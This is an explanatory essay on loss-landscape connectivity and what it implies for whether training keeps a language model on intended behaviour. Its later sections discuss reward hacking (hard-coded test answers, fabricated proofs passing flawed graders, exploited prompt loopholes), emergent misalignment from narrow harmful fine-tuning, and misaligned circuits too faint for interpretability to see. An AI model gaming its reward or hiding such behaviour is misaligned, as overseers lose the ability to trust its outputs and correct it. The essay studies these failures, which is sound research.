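The cues in these image experiments are artificial, and the researchers chose which networks would learn them. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Jeevesh Juneja and co-workers looked for different mechanisms in networks that were all trained the same way. They studied fine-tuned copies of one pretrained BERT model that differed only in the random seed, which sets the order of the examples and usually the starting weights of the new output layer.

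They used three text classification tasks, each with a separate diagnostic test that catches a particular shortcut:

- MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another. The matching test, HANS, includes pairs such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The cat scared the dog", which share all their words although the second does not follow from the first. A model that merely checks for shared words gets these wrong.
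- QQP asks whether two questions mean the same thing. PAWS-QQP tests this on questions whose words have been reordered.
- CoLA asks whether a sentence is grammatical. Its diagnostic test uses sentences from different linguistics papers than the training data.

For each pair of fine-tunes, Juneja and colleagues measured the loss on 512 examples from the original task, at steps of one tenth along the straight line between them. They then computed the line's convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any segment of it. The convexity gap can reveal a barrier that the usual definition misses. Suppose the loss falls from 1.0 to 0.2, rises to 0.8 in the middle, falls to 0.2 again and ends at 1.0. The barrier between the ends is zero, but the barrier between the two low points is 0.6. The researchers then grouped the fine-tunes so that those in the same group had small gaps between them.

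| Task and number of fine-tunes | Score on the original task, larger and smaller cluster | Score on the diagnostic test, larger and smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, 100 | 84.4% and 83.9% (accuracy) | 30.1% and 9.6% (accuracy) |
| QQP, 100 | 0.879 and 0.872 (F1) | 0.436 and 0.424 (F1) |
| CoLA, 48 | 0.601 and 0.600 (correlation) | 0.537 and 0.576 (correlation) |

F1 combines the fraction of a model's positive answers that are correct with the fraction of actual positives it finds. The correlation is between predicted and true labels.

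The result is clearest on MNLI. The two clusters scored almost equally on the original task, but the smaller one, with 12 of the 100 fine-tunes, scored far lower on the shared-word test. Those 12 behaved like models that treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. The other 88 made more use of grammar but had a different shortcut. They tended to label the second sentence as implied by the first whenever it was a grammatical part of the first, such as a clause. Both clusters scored below the 50% expected from guessing on the shared-word test, so the larger cluster did not simply learn the intended task.

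The other two tasks give weaker support. The QQP clusters differ by only 0.012 on the diagnostic test, PAWS-QQP, and they differ more on the original task relative to the spread within each cluster. Juneja and colleagues concede that PAWS-QQP may not capture the real difference between the clusters. On CoLA, a single fine-tuned model accounted for all the substantial barriers. It had the best diagnostic score, but one model is not enough to establish a pattern.

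They checked several other explanations. How sharply the loss rose around a fine-tune did not predict its diagnostic score well. Reordering neurons within each attention head using Ainsworth and colleagues' matching did not improve on the existing order, so the barriers probably did not come from reordered neurons. However, the plain distance between two fine-tunes in weight space strongly predicted their behavior. The fine-tunes might therefore generalize differently because they ended up far apart, with the barrier as a side effect.

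The clusters of QQP fine-tunes became more distinct during training. Fine-tunes near the boundary of the smaller cluster sometimes drifted to the larger one, but those near its center moved further in. Gaps measured on the training loss also predicted the MNLI fine-tunes' shared-word scores. Developers could therefore use these gaps to compare training runs without a diagnostic test, although they would still need one to find out which shortcut each cluster uses.

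Juneja and colleagues easily found a curve between fine-tuned models from each MNLI cluster along which the MNLI loss was nearly constant. However, the loss on the shared-word test peaked partway along the curve, where the models relied on the shortcut even more than those at the ends. Along the straight lines, the MNLI loss peaked but the loss on the shared-word test did not. In this case, a path found by keeping the training loss low was a worse guide to generalization than the straight line.

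RoBERTa's fine-tunes did better than BERT's on the shared-word test and showed no clear clusters, although the barriers between them were about as high. This limits how far the finding extends and suggests that barriers don't always divide models into groups with distinct behavior. Kirk's argument treats RoBERTa's fine-tunes as linearly connected, but the result supports only the absence of clusters.

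The clusters also mostly disappeared when Juneja and colleagues trained the new output layer first, with the rest of BERT frozen, and then fine-tuned the whole network. Training the output layer alone is a convex problem, so every run starts fine-tuning from about the same point. This suggests that on MNLI the random initialization of the output layer helps determine which cluster a run joins. It can't be the only cause, because the CoLA fine-tunes all started from the same output layer and differed only in the order of their data.

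### Evidence from more recent models

*Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space* (2026) compares adapters, small sets of weights added to a pretrained language model, trained on the same task in different languages. An English adapter that already works in another language has presumably learned something that doesn't depend on English. The paper reports no error barrier between the English adapter and one trained in the target language for question answering or for sentence inference, the task that MNLI also tests. For math problems, it reports a barrier on the line between the two adapters. Connectivity thus matched generalization across these tasks, as the BERT clusters would suggest.

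This evidence reveals less about mechanisms than the diagnostic tests do. Two adapters that solve a task equally well in the target language may still do it differently, like the two solutions of the two-feature model. Part of the pattern is also unavoidable, because an English adapter that fails in the target language has high error there and can't share a low-error region with the other adapter, whatever the error along the line between them.

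Tran and colleagues found a related pattern in transformers after reinitializing and retraining some or all of the layers. After matching, models with straight low-loss lines between them consistently generalized better than models without. But two models can do equally well on new data while relying on different features, provided those features still agree on that data.

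## Whether training travels along low-loss paths

A path of low training loss can join two networks with different mechanisms, but it affects the outcome of training only if training moves along it. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) presents an algorithm that reliably finds low-loss paths between networks trained from different random seeds, and suggests that all such networks may lie in one connected region. Even if they do, we would still know little about where a training run goes. In the linear network with two hidden units, for example, gradient steps never follow the circle of zero-loss solutions. The gradient of the loss is zero at every point on a zero-loss path, so something other than the gradient has to move the network along it.

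### What can move a network along a flat path

Weight decay is the simplest influence that can move a model along a low-loss path. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, trained the model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ on a single example, x₁ = x₂ = 1 with target 2, representing 1 + 1 = 2. Starting from (−1, 1), the weights reached about (0, 2) within some ten steps, and the training loss fell almost to zero. Over the next few hundred steps, weight decay moved them along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 to about (1, 1). The model at (1, 1) adds pairs of numbers correctly, whereas the model at (0, 2) gets most sums wrong.

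The loss has the same gradient for both weights, so it never changes their difference. The speed of the slide depends on the weight decay term λ(w₁² + w₂²), which shrinks the difference in proportion to e^(−2λt), where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. With λ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, the difference halves about every 350 steps, and halving λ doubles that time.

Musat proves a general version for smooth networks with squared loss, in the limit of very small steps and very weak weight decay. Close to the zero-loss set, the loss gradient is almost perpendicular to the set, so it only keeps the network near the set. Weight decay moves the network along the set in the direction that shrinks the weights fastest.

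This push does not depend on which solution the designers intended. If they had wanted the model to output 2x₁, the same run would still have ended at (1, 1), which is wrong whenever the two inputs differ. The result also depends on the scale of the features. With one example x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 and target 1, the smallest weights that fit are (0.2, 0.4), so the larger feature supplies 80% of the output.

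Weights can move along a flat direction without changing the network's function. In the network f = abx, for example, weight decay moves the solution (a, b) = (10, 0.1) along the hyperbola ab = 1 to (1, 1). *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) distinguishes flat directions that preserve the network's predictions on every input from those that preserve them only on the training data. Only movement along the second kind contributes to late improvement on new data.

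Gradient noise has limited ability to move a model along a low-loss path, because each training example changes the weights only in directions that affect the output on that example. In the two-feature model, every example with x₁ = x₂ pushes the weights along (1, 1), so noise from such examples never moves the model along the line between the two features. Noise from random batches also vanishes at exactly zero loss, because every example then has a zero gradient. It persists in ordinary classifiers because their loss never quite reaches zero.

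Randomly changing the targets during training, called label noise, keeps the gradients from vanishing. For f = abx, if the output misses the noisy target by r, a step of size η multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − 4η²r². Without noise, r is zero at a solution and the weights stop moving. If the target is randomly 0.5 or 1.5 at each step and η = 0.01, then r is about ±0.5 and a² − b² halves roughly every 7,000 steps. The weights therefore drift from (2, 0.5) towards (1, 1), where the loss curves upward least steeply. This drift is slow because its rate depends on the square of the step size.

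Training on a changed objective pushes the weights directly, but not always along the low-loss path. Suppose the two-feature model relies on x₂ alone, with weights (0, 1), and is fine-tuned on a clean example with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and target 1. Training changes only w₁ and ends at (1, 1). This model is right on clean data but still responds to x₂ as strongly as before, like the image classifiers that kept relying on the colored box. If training keeps the old example and adds the clean one with a small weight, the model instead stays close to the old zero-loss line as it moves to (1, 0), the only setting that fits both examples.

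### Curvature that pushes training back

Noise can also keep a network in one basin even when low-loss paths lead out of it. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) attribute this to entropic barriers, stretches of a path where the loss is low but the surrounding valley is narrow.

Let y be the position along the bottom of a valley and x the distance from the bottom, with loss ½g(y)x². The bottom is flat, and g(y) measures how steep the walls are. Noise of strength T keeps moving the network off the bottom, and the typical value of x² is T/g(y). Away from the bottom, the loss has a slope in y that averages ½g′(y)T/g(y), which pushes the network towards less steep walls. The push is the same as if the valley floor had a height of (T/2) ln g(y). Di Carlo and colleagues write T ln g(y), without the ½, but the direction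 is the same.

In the long run, the network spends time at each y in proportion to 1/√g(y), so quadrupling the curvature g(y) halves the time. Real networks have many steep directions, whose effects multiply. If the curvature doubles in each of 100 directions halfway along a path, the network is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times less likely to be there than at the ends. A moderate rise in curvature could therefore block a path even if the loss along it is constant.

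Di Carlo and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and connected them by paths found with Draxler and colleagues' elastic band method. The loss along the paths was often lower than at the ends, but the curvature, measured by the largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian, rose sharply away from the ends.

Networks started at points inside a path and trained with a modified form of SGD drifted back towards the nearer end, even where this raised the loss. The modified SGD takes 15 ordinary steps and then moves the network back to the nearest point on the path. Smaller batches and higher learning rates, which increase the noise, sped up the return. Momentum and Adam also strengthened the effect.

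When the networks were not forced back to the path, they wandered off in other directions. SGD evidently does not travel along these paths, but because the experiment relied on the forced return, it does not show that SGD would stay near the ends if left free. The elastic band method also searches for low loss without considering curvature, so flatter paths may exist. Some rise in curvature is expected anyway, since SGD favors flat regions and the ends are points that SGD reached.

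Di Carlo and colleagues also measured curvature without the elastic band. They repeated Frankle and colleagues' branching experiment with ResNet-20 and measured curvature along the straight lines between the copies. The loss barrier shrank quickly as the copies branched later, but the bump in curvature persisted at later branching points. A ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern. They suggest that entropic barriers might also separate solutions that generalize from solutions that overfit. They did not test this, and they trained all their pairs of networks in the same way on the same task.

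The number of flat directions is another obstacle. By the earlier count, VGG-16 has about 14.2 million of them on CIFAR-10, so a random step among them has, on average, only about 1/3,800 of its length along any one chosen direction. Undirected drift is therefore a poor way to find a particular path, though it could still reach a given kind of solution, since many paths may lead there.

### Runs often commit before they reach the solution set

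The selection among solutions can also happen earlier, while the loss is still high. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained small networks on MNIST and stopped at many points. From each point they continued with the full training set at every step, which removes the batch noise, so the network settled toward the bottom of the valley it was already in. They compared the valleys by which test images the resulting networks got wrong, which does not depend on the order of the neurons.

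Early in training, continuing from different stopping points led to different valleys, and later stopping points led to flatter valleys with lower test loss. After a certain time, called the freezing time, all continuations ended in similar places. More noise delayed freezing. In most settings, freezing came no later than the moment when the network first classified every training image correctly. In these runs, the descent therefore mostly determined the valley, before there was any low-loss path to travel along. The experiment is small, and the solutions hardly differed in test accuracy.

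*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) includes a related 2022 study by Yunis and co-workers, in which runs that shared their early training ended in a high-dimensional convex region of low loss. The networks at the corners of this region were each accurate but still differed, with only a small number of correct predictions common to all of them.

### Training as sampling

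Another approach is to measure how much of weight space each kind of solution takes up, regardless of the path training takes. Suppose one repeatedly draws random weights and keeps only the networks that fit the training data. The share of these networks that compute a function f is f's Bayesian posterior probability. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compares this probability with the share of training runs that end at f.

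Their main test used networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, trained on 10,000 MNIST images to tell odd digits from even ones. They treated two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test images, which allows about 10³⁰ functions. They trained the network a million times and estimated the posterior with a million samples from a Gaussian process, a standard approximation for wide networks. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods, and the two estimates of each such function's probability were usually within a factor of ten of each other. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior.

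The agreement weakened when the researchers replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones. SGD's error was then 13.4%, against 5.8% for the posterior, and only 24.3% of SGD's results were functions that both methods found. Mingard and colleagues expect agreement only where the volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, enough to outweigh everything else that affects a run.

If training were sampling that had reached equilibrium, connectivity would affect only how long a run took to get there. At equilibrium, the probability of being at each solution no longer changes, so if loophole solutions held 90% of the posterior mass, 90% of runs would be at a loophole, wherever they started. Away from equilibrium, the outcome depends on the starting point and the route. A run that begins at an intended solution may never leave it, even if a flat path connects it to a larger region of loopholes.

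A single training run does not appear to reach equilibrium across the whole solution set. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD would sample like a physical system at fixed temperature if its noise were constant and equally strong in every direction, but real SGD noise meets neither condition. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017), SGD with a constant learning rate moves to an optimum and then bounces around it, so it samples the region around one solution.

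The MNIST result can also be explained without assuming that training reaches equilibrium. Each run began from fresh random weights and, in the main test, stopped at the first pass with no training errors, so it had no time to move along the solution set. Mingard and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation: solutions with more volume tend to have larger basins of attraction, so more random starts lead to them. They warn that arguments from equilibrium may hold only over impractically long training. Because fine-tuning always starts from the same pretrained weights, their result is a poor guide to it.

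### Grokking: a change of mechanism at low training loss

Grokking is the clearest case of a network that changes its mechanism while its training loss stays low. The network fits its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time, and then improves sharply on the new data. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside the network.

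"Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The trained network turns each number into rotations at five "key frequencies" and combines the rotations of the two numbers. Each frequency sets how fast the rotation turns as the number increases. Removing these frequencies from the output destroyed performance, and removing everything else improved it.

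The researchers used the same operation to track the network during training. The loss without the key frequencies, measured on the training data, indicates how well the network does by memorizing, while the loss with only the key frequencies indicates how far it has developed the general method.

| Phase | Epochs | Ordinary loss | Without key frequencies | Key frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
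| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | Falls | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Both stay flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

During the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, the network gradually replaced one mechanism with another while its training loss barely changed. Training therefore followed a low-loss path between the two mechanisms.

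Nanda and colleagues' results suggest that grokking involves steady progress. They mention Beren Millidge's suggestion that it might instead be a random walk along the solution set. However, each step used the whole training set, so there was no batch noise to drive a walk, and the squared size of the weights fell throughout circuit formation. Without weight decay or another form of regularization, the networks did not grok, and with less weight decay they took much longer. Along the path, the data loss stayed flat while the full objective, which includes weight decay, decreased.

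*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) reports that runs without weight decay showed comparable growth in one measure of curvature but did not generalize, so this growth was not enough to cause generalization.

Training can also move a network from a general solution back to memorization. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes an account by Varma and co-workers in which a memorizing circuit and a general circuit compete, and weight decay favors the one that does the job with smaller weights. They predicted that a network that has learned the general method will go back to memorizing if training continues on too few examples, because memorizing a short list takes smaller weights. Experiments then confirmed this effect, called "ungrokking". According to the same review, researchers can also induce or eliminate grokking by changing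 the size of the initial weights.

These networks were small and trained on tasks with an exact rule. Weight decay favored the general method because that method needed smaller weights. It would also favor a loophole that needed smaller weights than the intended behavior.

### A dispute about basins and algorithms

In *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms*, Mikhail Samin argues that a network builds the memorizing algorithm and the general one at the same time. In his account, memorization dominates the output and accounts for nearly all of the fall in loss, while the gradient also points slightly towards the general method. He contrasts this with the picture he says many people have, in which a network settles in the basin of one algorithm, moves around at the bottom and eventually finds a route to another by chance.

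Samin worries that AI developers might not be able to keep a network aligned by giving a well-behaved algorithm a large basin. If a misaligned algorithm could reach a lower loss, training might slowly build it up alongside the well-behaved one, too faintly for interpretability tools to distinguish it from noise. He calls this speculative and notes that large language models, unlike the grokking networks, do not have far more weights than they need.

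A commenter on *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* argued that grokking is no evidence against matching basins to algorithms. The commenter counts two points as sharing a basin only if internal symmetries turn one into the other, so that they have the same intermediate representations. By this definition, adding or removing any piece of circuitry moves the network to a new basin, and a mixture of two algorithms is a separate basin. The commenter says a grokking network passes through dozens of basins before it settles in the largest.

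Much of this disagreement is about the word "basin". Samin means a region that looks like one valley in the loss, and the commenter means a set of networks that work in the same way. Both accept that the network's circuits change gradually while its training loss stays low. On the commenter's definition, basins match algorithms by construction, but they need not be surrounded by higher loss, and without that barrier they give developers no way to hold a network in place.

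Samin says that the general circuit starts forming almost from the beginning, whereas Nanda and colleagues describe the key frequencies as unused during the first 1,400 epochs, about a tenth of the time the network took to finish grokking. The circuit formed long before test performance improved, but mostly after the network had memorized the data. The old picture therefore has the order of events roughly right, but is wrong that the network finds the general solution by luck. Measuring the loss on the straight line between the memorizing network and the finished one would show whether they share a linear basin.

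Samin's worry still applies after the dispute, but more narrowly. A hidden algorithm grows only if something in training favors it, and in these networks weight decay and the small remaining loss together did so. If the intended behavior already has the lowest loss and the smallest weights, this mechanism gives a competing algorithm no advantage.

### Moving along the solution set on purpose

Developers could follow low-loss paths deliberately instead of waiting for training to drift along them. *Race Along Rashomon Ridge*, written during a 2022 research program in AI safety, examines whether a path of equally good networks joins any two optimal ones, and proposes using such paths to find networks that are easier to interpret. Statisticians call the set of all models that fit some data about equally well a "Rashomon set". The search for interpretable networks might succeed because, according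 to *Why are there many equally good models?* (2026), a large set of good models is likely to include simple, interpretable or fair ones.

One version of the idea is to search along the ridge for a network in which some neuron's output weights are all zero, delete that neuron, and repeat until no more neurons can be deleted. The follow-up post, *Finding Skeletons on Rashomon Ridge* (Udell, Park and NickyP, 2022), uses "skeleton" for the small set of weights that the network needs to perform its task. Moving along the ridge could remove the other weights.

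In a comment on that post, Charlie Steiner describes a path like the one in Kuditipudi and colleagues' proof, along which unused neurons become a different model and take over from the first. Steiner writes that SGD would rarely produce the intermediate networks, even though the ridge contains them, but that a developer could follow the path by editing the weights directly.

The developer would need a way to tell which direction is better. The number of neurons in use is easy to measure, but minimizing it at constant training loss leads to whichever solution needs the fewest neurons, which could be the loophole. To steer towards the intended solution, the developer needs inputs on which the two kinds of solution behave differently, and those inputs must lie outside the data that defines the ridge.

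## Intended and loophole solutions: separate basins or one region

If a barrier of high loss separated intended solutions from loophole solutions, a model that started on the intended side would stay there during further training and would need less steering by hand. There are serious arguments on both sides about whether such a barrier exists. Judging them requires knowing which loss the barrier would be in and which of the two solutions scores better.

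### Which loss, and which solution scores better

Training depends only on its objective, which in reinforcement learning is the reward, usually with a penalty added. The loss to measure between two models is therefore the negative of that objective, with the loophole left open. A loss that measured performance on the task the designers intended would rise from an intended solution to a loophole solution almost by definition, but that rise would not stop training from moving to the loophole solution, because training does not use that loss.

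The same path can be flat in one loss and have a barrier in another. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, used Garipov and colleagues' method to train curves between pairs of image classifiers. Some classifiers were trained normally and others adversarially, to resist images with small changes designed to fool them. The ordinary loss had no barrier on any curve, but the loss on the altered images had a barrier on every curve, even between two adversarially trained networks. Training the curve on altered images could produce a robust path, so the barrier depended partly on the choice of curve.

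Intended and loophole solutions sometimes score equally. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) describes a reward as a compression of everything the designers care about into one number, so very different answers can earn the same score. One of its examples is a flawed grader that gives a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same mark. A model that writes valid proofs and one that fabricates arguments are then both solutions, and one can ask whether a barrier separates them, as with any other pair of solutions.

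The scores have to be almost exactly equal for this to be the right question. Reinforcement learning often subtracts a penalty, β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of a reference model. Suppose the reference model uses a loophole on a fraction q of the problems, and the loophole earns Δ more reward than an honest attempt. The penalized objective is highest when the model uses the loophole with probability p, where

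p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) · e^(Δ/β)

If Δ is zero, then p = q and the model behaves as it did before. With q = 0.001 and β = 0.001, an advantage of only Δ = 0.01 raises p to about 96%.

When the loophole scores better, the usual definition of a barrier can report one even if the loss never rises. Suppose a coding model solves 70% of its training problems honestly, and could pass the tests on all of them by hard-coding the expected answers. Let s be the log-odds that it hard-codes, so the probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and let the loss be the share of problems it fails, 0.3(1 − p). Moving s from −14 to 14 takes p from about one in a million to almost 1, and the loss falls steadily from 0.3 to 0. Yet subtracting the straight-line average of the two end losses gives a barrier of 0.10, because the loss stays near 0.3 for a while as the average falls. Subtracting their mean gives 0.15, with the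 peak at the starting model. Kiss and colleagues define the barrier only for two networks with about equal loss, which excludes this case. Here it is more useful to check whether the loss ever rises above that of the intended model.

In this example it never does, so the intended behavior isn't a minimum. But the slope towards the loophole can be tiny. It is 0.3p(1 − p), or about 0.0000003 at the start. If training follows the exact gradient, a model that hard-codes one in 10,000 answers takes nearly 100 times as long to make hard-coding common as a model that hard-codes one in 100. Real training estimates the slope from the model's own answers, so if none of them use the loophole, training doesn't push the model towards it. The intended behavior can therefore last a long time even without a barrier in the loss.

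### The argument for separate basins

The argument for a wall goes as follows:

1. Intended and loophole solutions compute their answers differently.
2. If two networks rely on different mechanisms, no straight low-loss path joins them, even after neuron matching.
3. Intended and loophole solutions therefore lie in different linear basins.
4. Training stays in the linear basin that it reaches early on.

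If this is right, a developer who gets a model into the intended basin early can then train it hard without it learning the loophole. Lubana and colleagues' results on image classifiers and Juneja and colleagues' results on BERT clusters support the link between mechanisms and barriers. Frankle and colleagues' branching experiment supports the claim that training stays in its basin, and the curvature that Di Carlo and colleagues measured could help keep a network there.

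The two solutions compute differently almost by definition, since they must give different outputs on some inputs, but the difference can be small. A coding model could contain everything it needs to solve the problems as intended, plus a check that recognizes the test inputs and switches to stored answers. On the training problems the computed answer and the stored answer are the same, so a model with the check at half strength would still pass. Like the weights in the two-feature model, the check could then grow from nothing to full strength along a straight line without raising the loss.

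No published experiment appears to have measured the training loss along a path between a model that does the intended task and one that cheats at it. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It studies a mild loophole in competitive programming, where a slow program can pass tests with small inputs but run out of time on large ones. The researchers trained separate copies of one supervised fine-tune by reinforcement learning, changing only the reward. The loosest reward required a program to pass only the tests with inputs shorter than 100, and the strictest required passing all of them. They did this with models of 7 and 32 billion weights, and tested the larger model in three settings: plain reasoning, reasoning with a Python tool, and work in a terminal.

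They then scored the models on hard held-out problems with the full set of tests. Models trained on a loose reward ran out of time or memory more often, and models trained on a strict reward gave more wrong answers, so all of them solved nearly the same share of problems. Along the straight line between a loose and a strict model, one kind of failure gradually replaced the other, and the share solved stayed nearly constant. It stayed nearly constant even half the line's length beyond either end. The models failed only much further out, mostly because they ran out of tokens before finishing an answer.

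The share solved measures success on the full tests, while the loose model was trained on a reward for passing the small ones. Any program that passes the full tests also passes the small ones, so the share solved is a lower bound on the loose reward. That share is flat along the path, and time-limit failures decline smoothly towards the strict end, so the loose reward probably declines gently too, with no dip in the middle. If so, these two models share a linear basin.

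Someone who thinks a barrier separates intended and loophole solutions could object that slow and fast programs come from the same skill, so the premise about different mechanisms doesn't apply. Some of the failing programs were indeed just slow. When Zheng and colleagues allowed 100 times as much running time, between 16% and 40% of the programs that had run out of time or memory passed the full tests. The objection has some force, and nobody has yet run the decisive test, which would use a loophole that bypasses the task altogether, such as hard-coded answers. But there is some evidence that the models along the line differ in more than speed. The total number of hard problems solved hardly changed, yet 47.2% of them were solvable at some points on the line and its extensions but not at others. Every model solved 24.4%, and none solved 28.5%.

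If someone found a barrier between intended and loophole solutions, that would not show that they lie in separate basins either. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compares 50 small transformers that learned the same number theory task, each with about 99% accuracy. The paper finds that they compute equivalent functions, yet on the straight lines between the 1,225 pairs, accuracy at the worst point was between 11% and 82%, and 44% on average. The researchers did not match the neurons first, so the barriers may come from neuron order and similar symmetries. To attribute a barrier to the loophole, one would also need to measure the barriers between pairs of models that learned the intended solution.

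### Whether training stays in its basin

If training stayed in the first basin it reached, a model that had found the intended solution would be protected from the loophole. The clearest evidence against this premise comes from a model that ended up exploiting the loophole, which Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. They trained the model, which has 3 billion weights, on 24,379 math problems whose prompts contained a loophole. Its reward rose to about 0.9 within about 50 steps. Its true reward, measured on problems without the loophole, peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data, and reached zero after two.

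At its best, this model scored about 0.5 without the loophole and 0.9 with it, so it had no intended solution to stay in. The separate-basins argument applies only if both solutions are minima, so it doesn't help a developer whose model can score higher by cheating than by doing the task.

Deng and colleagues also measured how much the direction of weight change shifted during training. For each weight matrix, they found the dominant direction of the total change since the start of training, at step 20 and again at step 80, and compared the two. A similarity of 1 means that the direction stayed the same. The similarity averaged about 0.8 in a run without cheating. In the cheating run it was roughly 0.2 lower, and in the worst layers it sometimes fell below 0.1. The cheating run therefore changed direction more than the clean one, but because each run was compared only with its own past, the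 result does not give the angle between the two runs. The paper also does not measure a barrier between their end points.

Based on this result, the researchers trained the model briefly on clean examples, recorded the main directions in which its weights changed, and then allowed reinforcement learning to move the weights only along those directions. The true reward after two passes was between 0.51 and 0.53. They also tried two methods that favor flat regions of the loss, which should help if loopholes sit in narrow valleys, as earlier work had suggested. After one pass these models had true rewards of 0.39 and 0.44, better than plain reinforcement learning, but after two passes both were at zero. Curvature may slow the move to a loophole with higher reward, but it did not prevent it in this experiment. The study is preliminary and uses one small model, so the numbers may not hold for larger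 ones.

### Narrow and general solutions

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, also becomes harmful on unrelated questions. Two solutions fit such data. In the medical case, a narrow solution gives bad medical advice but otherwise behaves normally, while a general solution is harmful everywhere. Like intended and loophole solutions, they agree on the training data and differ elsewhere. The narrow solution corresponds to the intended one because a developer would prefer it.

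*Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, a research update posted to a forum in 2025, compares a general solution, in which a model is misaligned across topics, with a narrow one, in which it gives bad advice only on medicine. Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice led to the general solution. The model gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions and bad advice on about 60% of medical ones. Diluting the data with good advice on other topics didn't produce the narrow solution. When a sixth of the data was bad, the model still became generally misaligned, and with much less it hardly learned to give bad advice. The researchers got a narrow model only by adding a KL penalty that kept its answers on other topics close to those of the original chat model. The narrow model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers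 to the general questions.

They trained three such pairs, one using a single vector added to the activations of one layer and the other two using adapters of different sizes at that layer. In every pair, the general solution reached a lower loss on the medical data with a smaller change to the model. When they mixed random noise into the trained weights, the narrow solution's loss rose faster. When they removed the KL penalty from narrow models and continued training, the models became general.

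The preferred solution therefore scored worse, and it lasted only while the penalty was applied. Ordinary training moved from the narrow solution to the general one, so a high barrier between them is unlikely, at least along the route that training took. A commenter on the post asked whether a low-loss tunnel connects the two solutions or a barrier separates them. The post doesn't measure the loss along a path between them, so the question is still open. Answering it would take little compute, because the solutions differ only in a vector or a small adapter.

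Another commenter found it odd that general misalignment should do better than narrow misalignment at giving bad medical advice. One of the researchers suggested that a narrow model needs a gate that recognizes medical questions, and that the training loss heavily penalizes the gate's rare mistakes. Suppose the general model gives each word of the bad advice a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. The narrow model gives 0.6 on 95% of the words but 0.01 on the 5% where its gate fails. Its average probability is higher, at 0.57, but so is its loss, at 0.72. The commenter doubted that the gate would fail so often, since language models are good at recognizing medical questions. The general rule's simplicity may matter more than the gate's mistakes, because a rule without a condition is easier to learn than one with a condition.

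Testing a model's behavior can also miss the general solution. With a weaker KL penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers at first, but became generally misaligned when the researchers scaled up the trained weights. These models had learned the general direction, but too weakly for it to show in their answers. This resembles Samin's worry about a second algorithm that grows too faintly to detect, although here the researchers detected it simply by scaling the weights.

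If such data had several basins, different ways of training should sometimes land in different ones. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for them by fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight model on risky financial advice with several learning rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raise and lower the rate. They searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better behavior on general questions. The largest such difference in behavior was small and shrank as they asked more questions, which suggests that it was mostly noise. In most of their experiments, lower training loss predicted greater misalignment. They conclude that the runs may all have reached the same minimum, or different minima that are equally misaligned. All the runs started from the same model and trained only an adapter, so they explored a small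 part of weight space.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can take a model back and forth between misaligned and aligned behavior. At first, a few good examples seemed enough to undo the misalignment at once, but this was largely an artifact of differences in response length. The models still cycled repeatedly between the two behaviors after the researchers evened out the lengths. These cycles show how easily a new objective moves a model. They don't rule out separate basins, because the training data changed with each half of the cycle, and a barrier in the old objective could not have stopped a model trained on the new one.

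### The argument for one region

The opposing argument has three premises:

1. Wide networks have connected solution sets.
2. Fine-tunes of one pretrained model share a linear basin.
3. A model that learned a loophole and a model that learned the intended task are usually fine-tunes of the same pretrained model.

So a low-loss path, probably a straight one, joins the intended and loophole solutions, and no loss barrier protects the intended one. The first premise alone would be enough for a curved path, and the other two are enough for the straight one. This argument has an advantage over the one for separate basins because it does not require the two models to work in the same way.

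The strongest form of the first premise also covers loopholes that score better than the intended solution. Nguyen proved that every sublevel set of the loss is connected in extremely wide networks, so a path leads from the intended model to such a loophole without the loss ever rising above the intended model's. For networks of ordinary size, the evidence for the premise is the low-loss curves that researchers have found by search, and training need not follow them.

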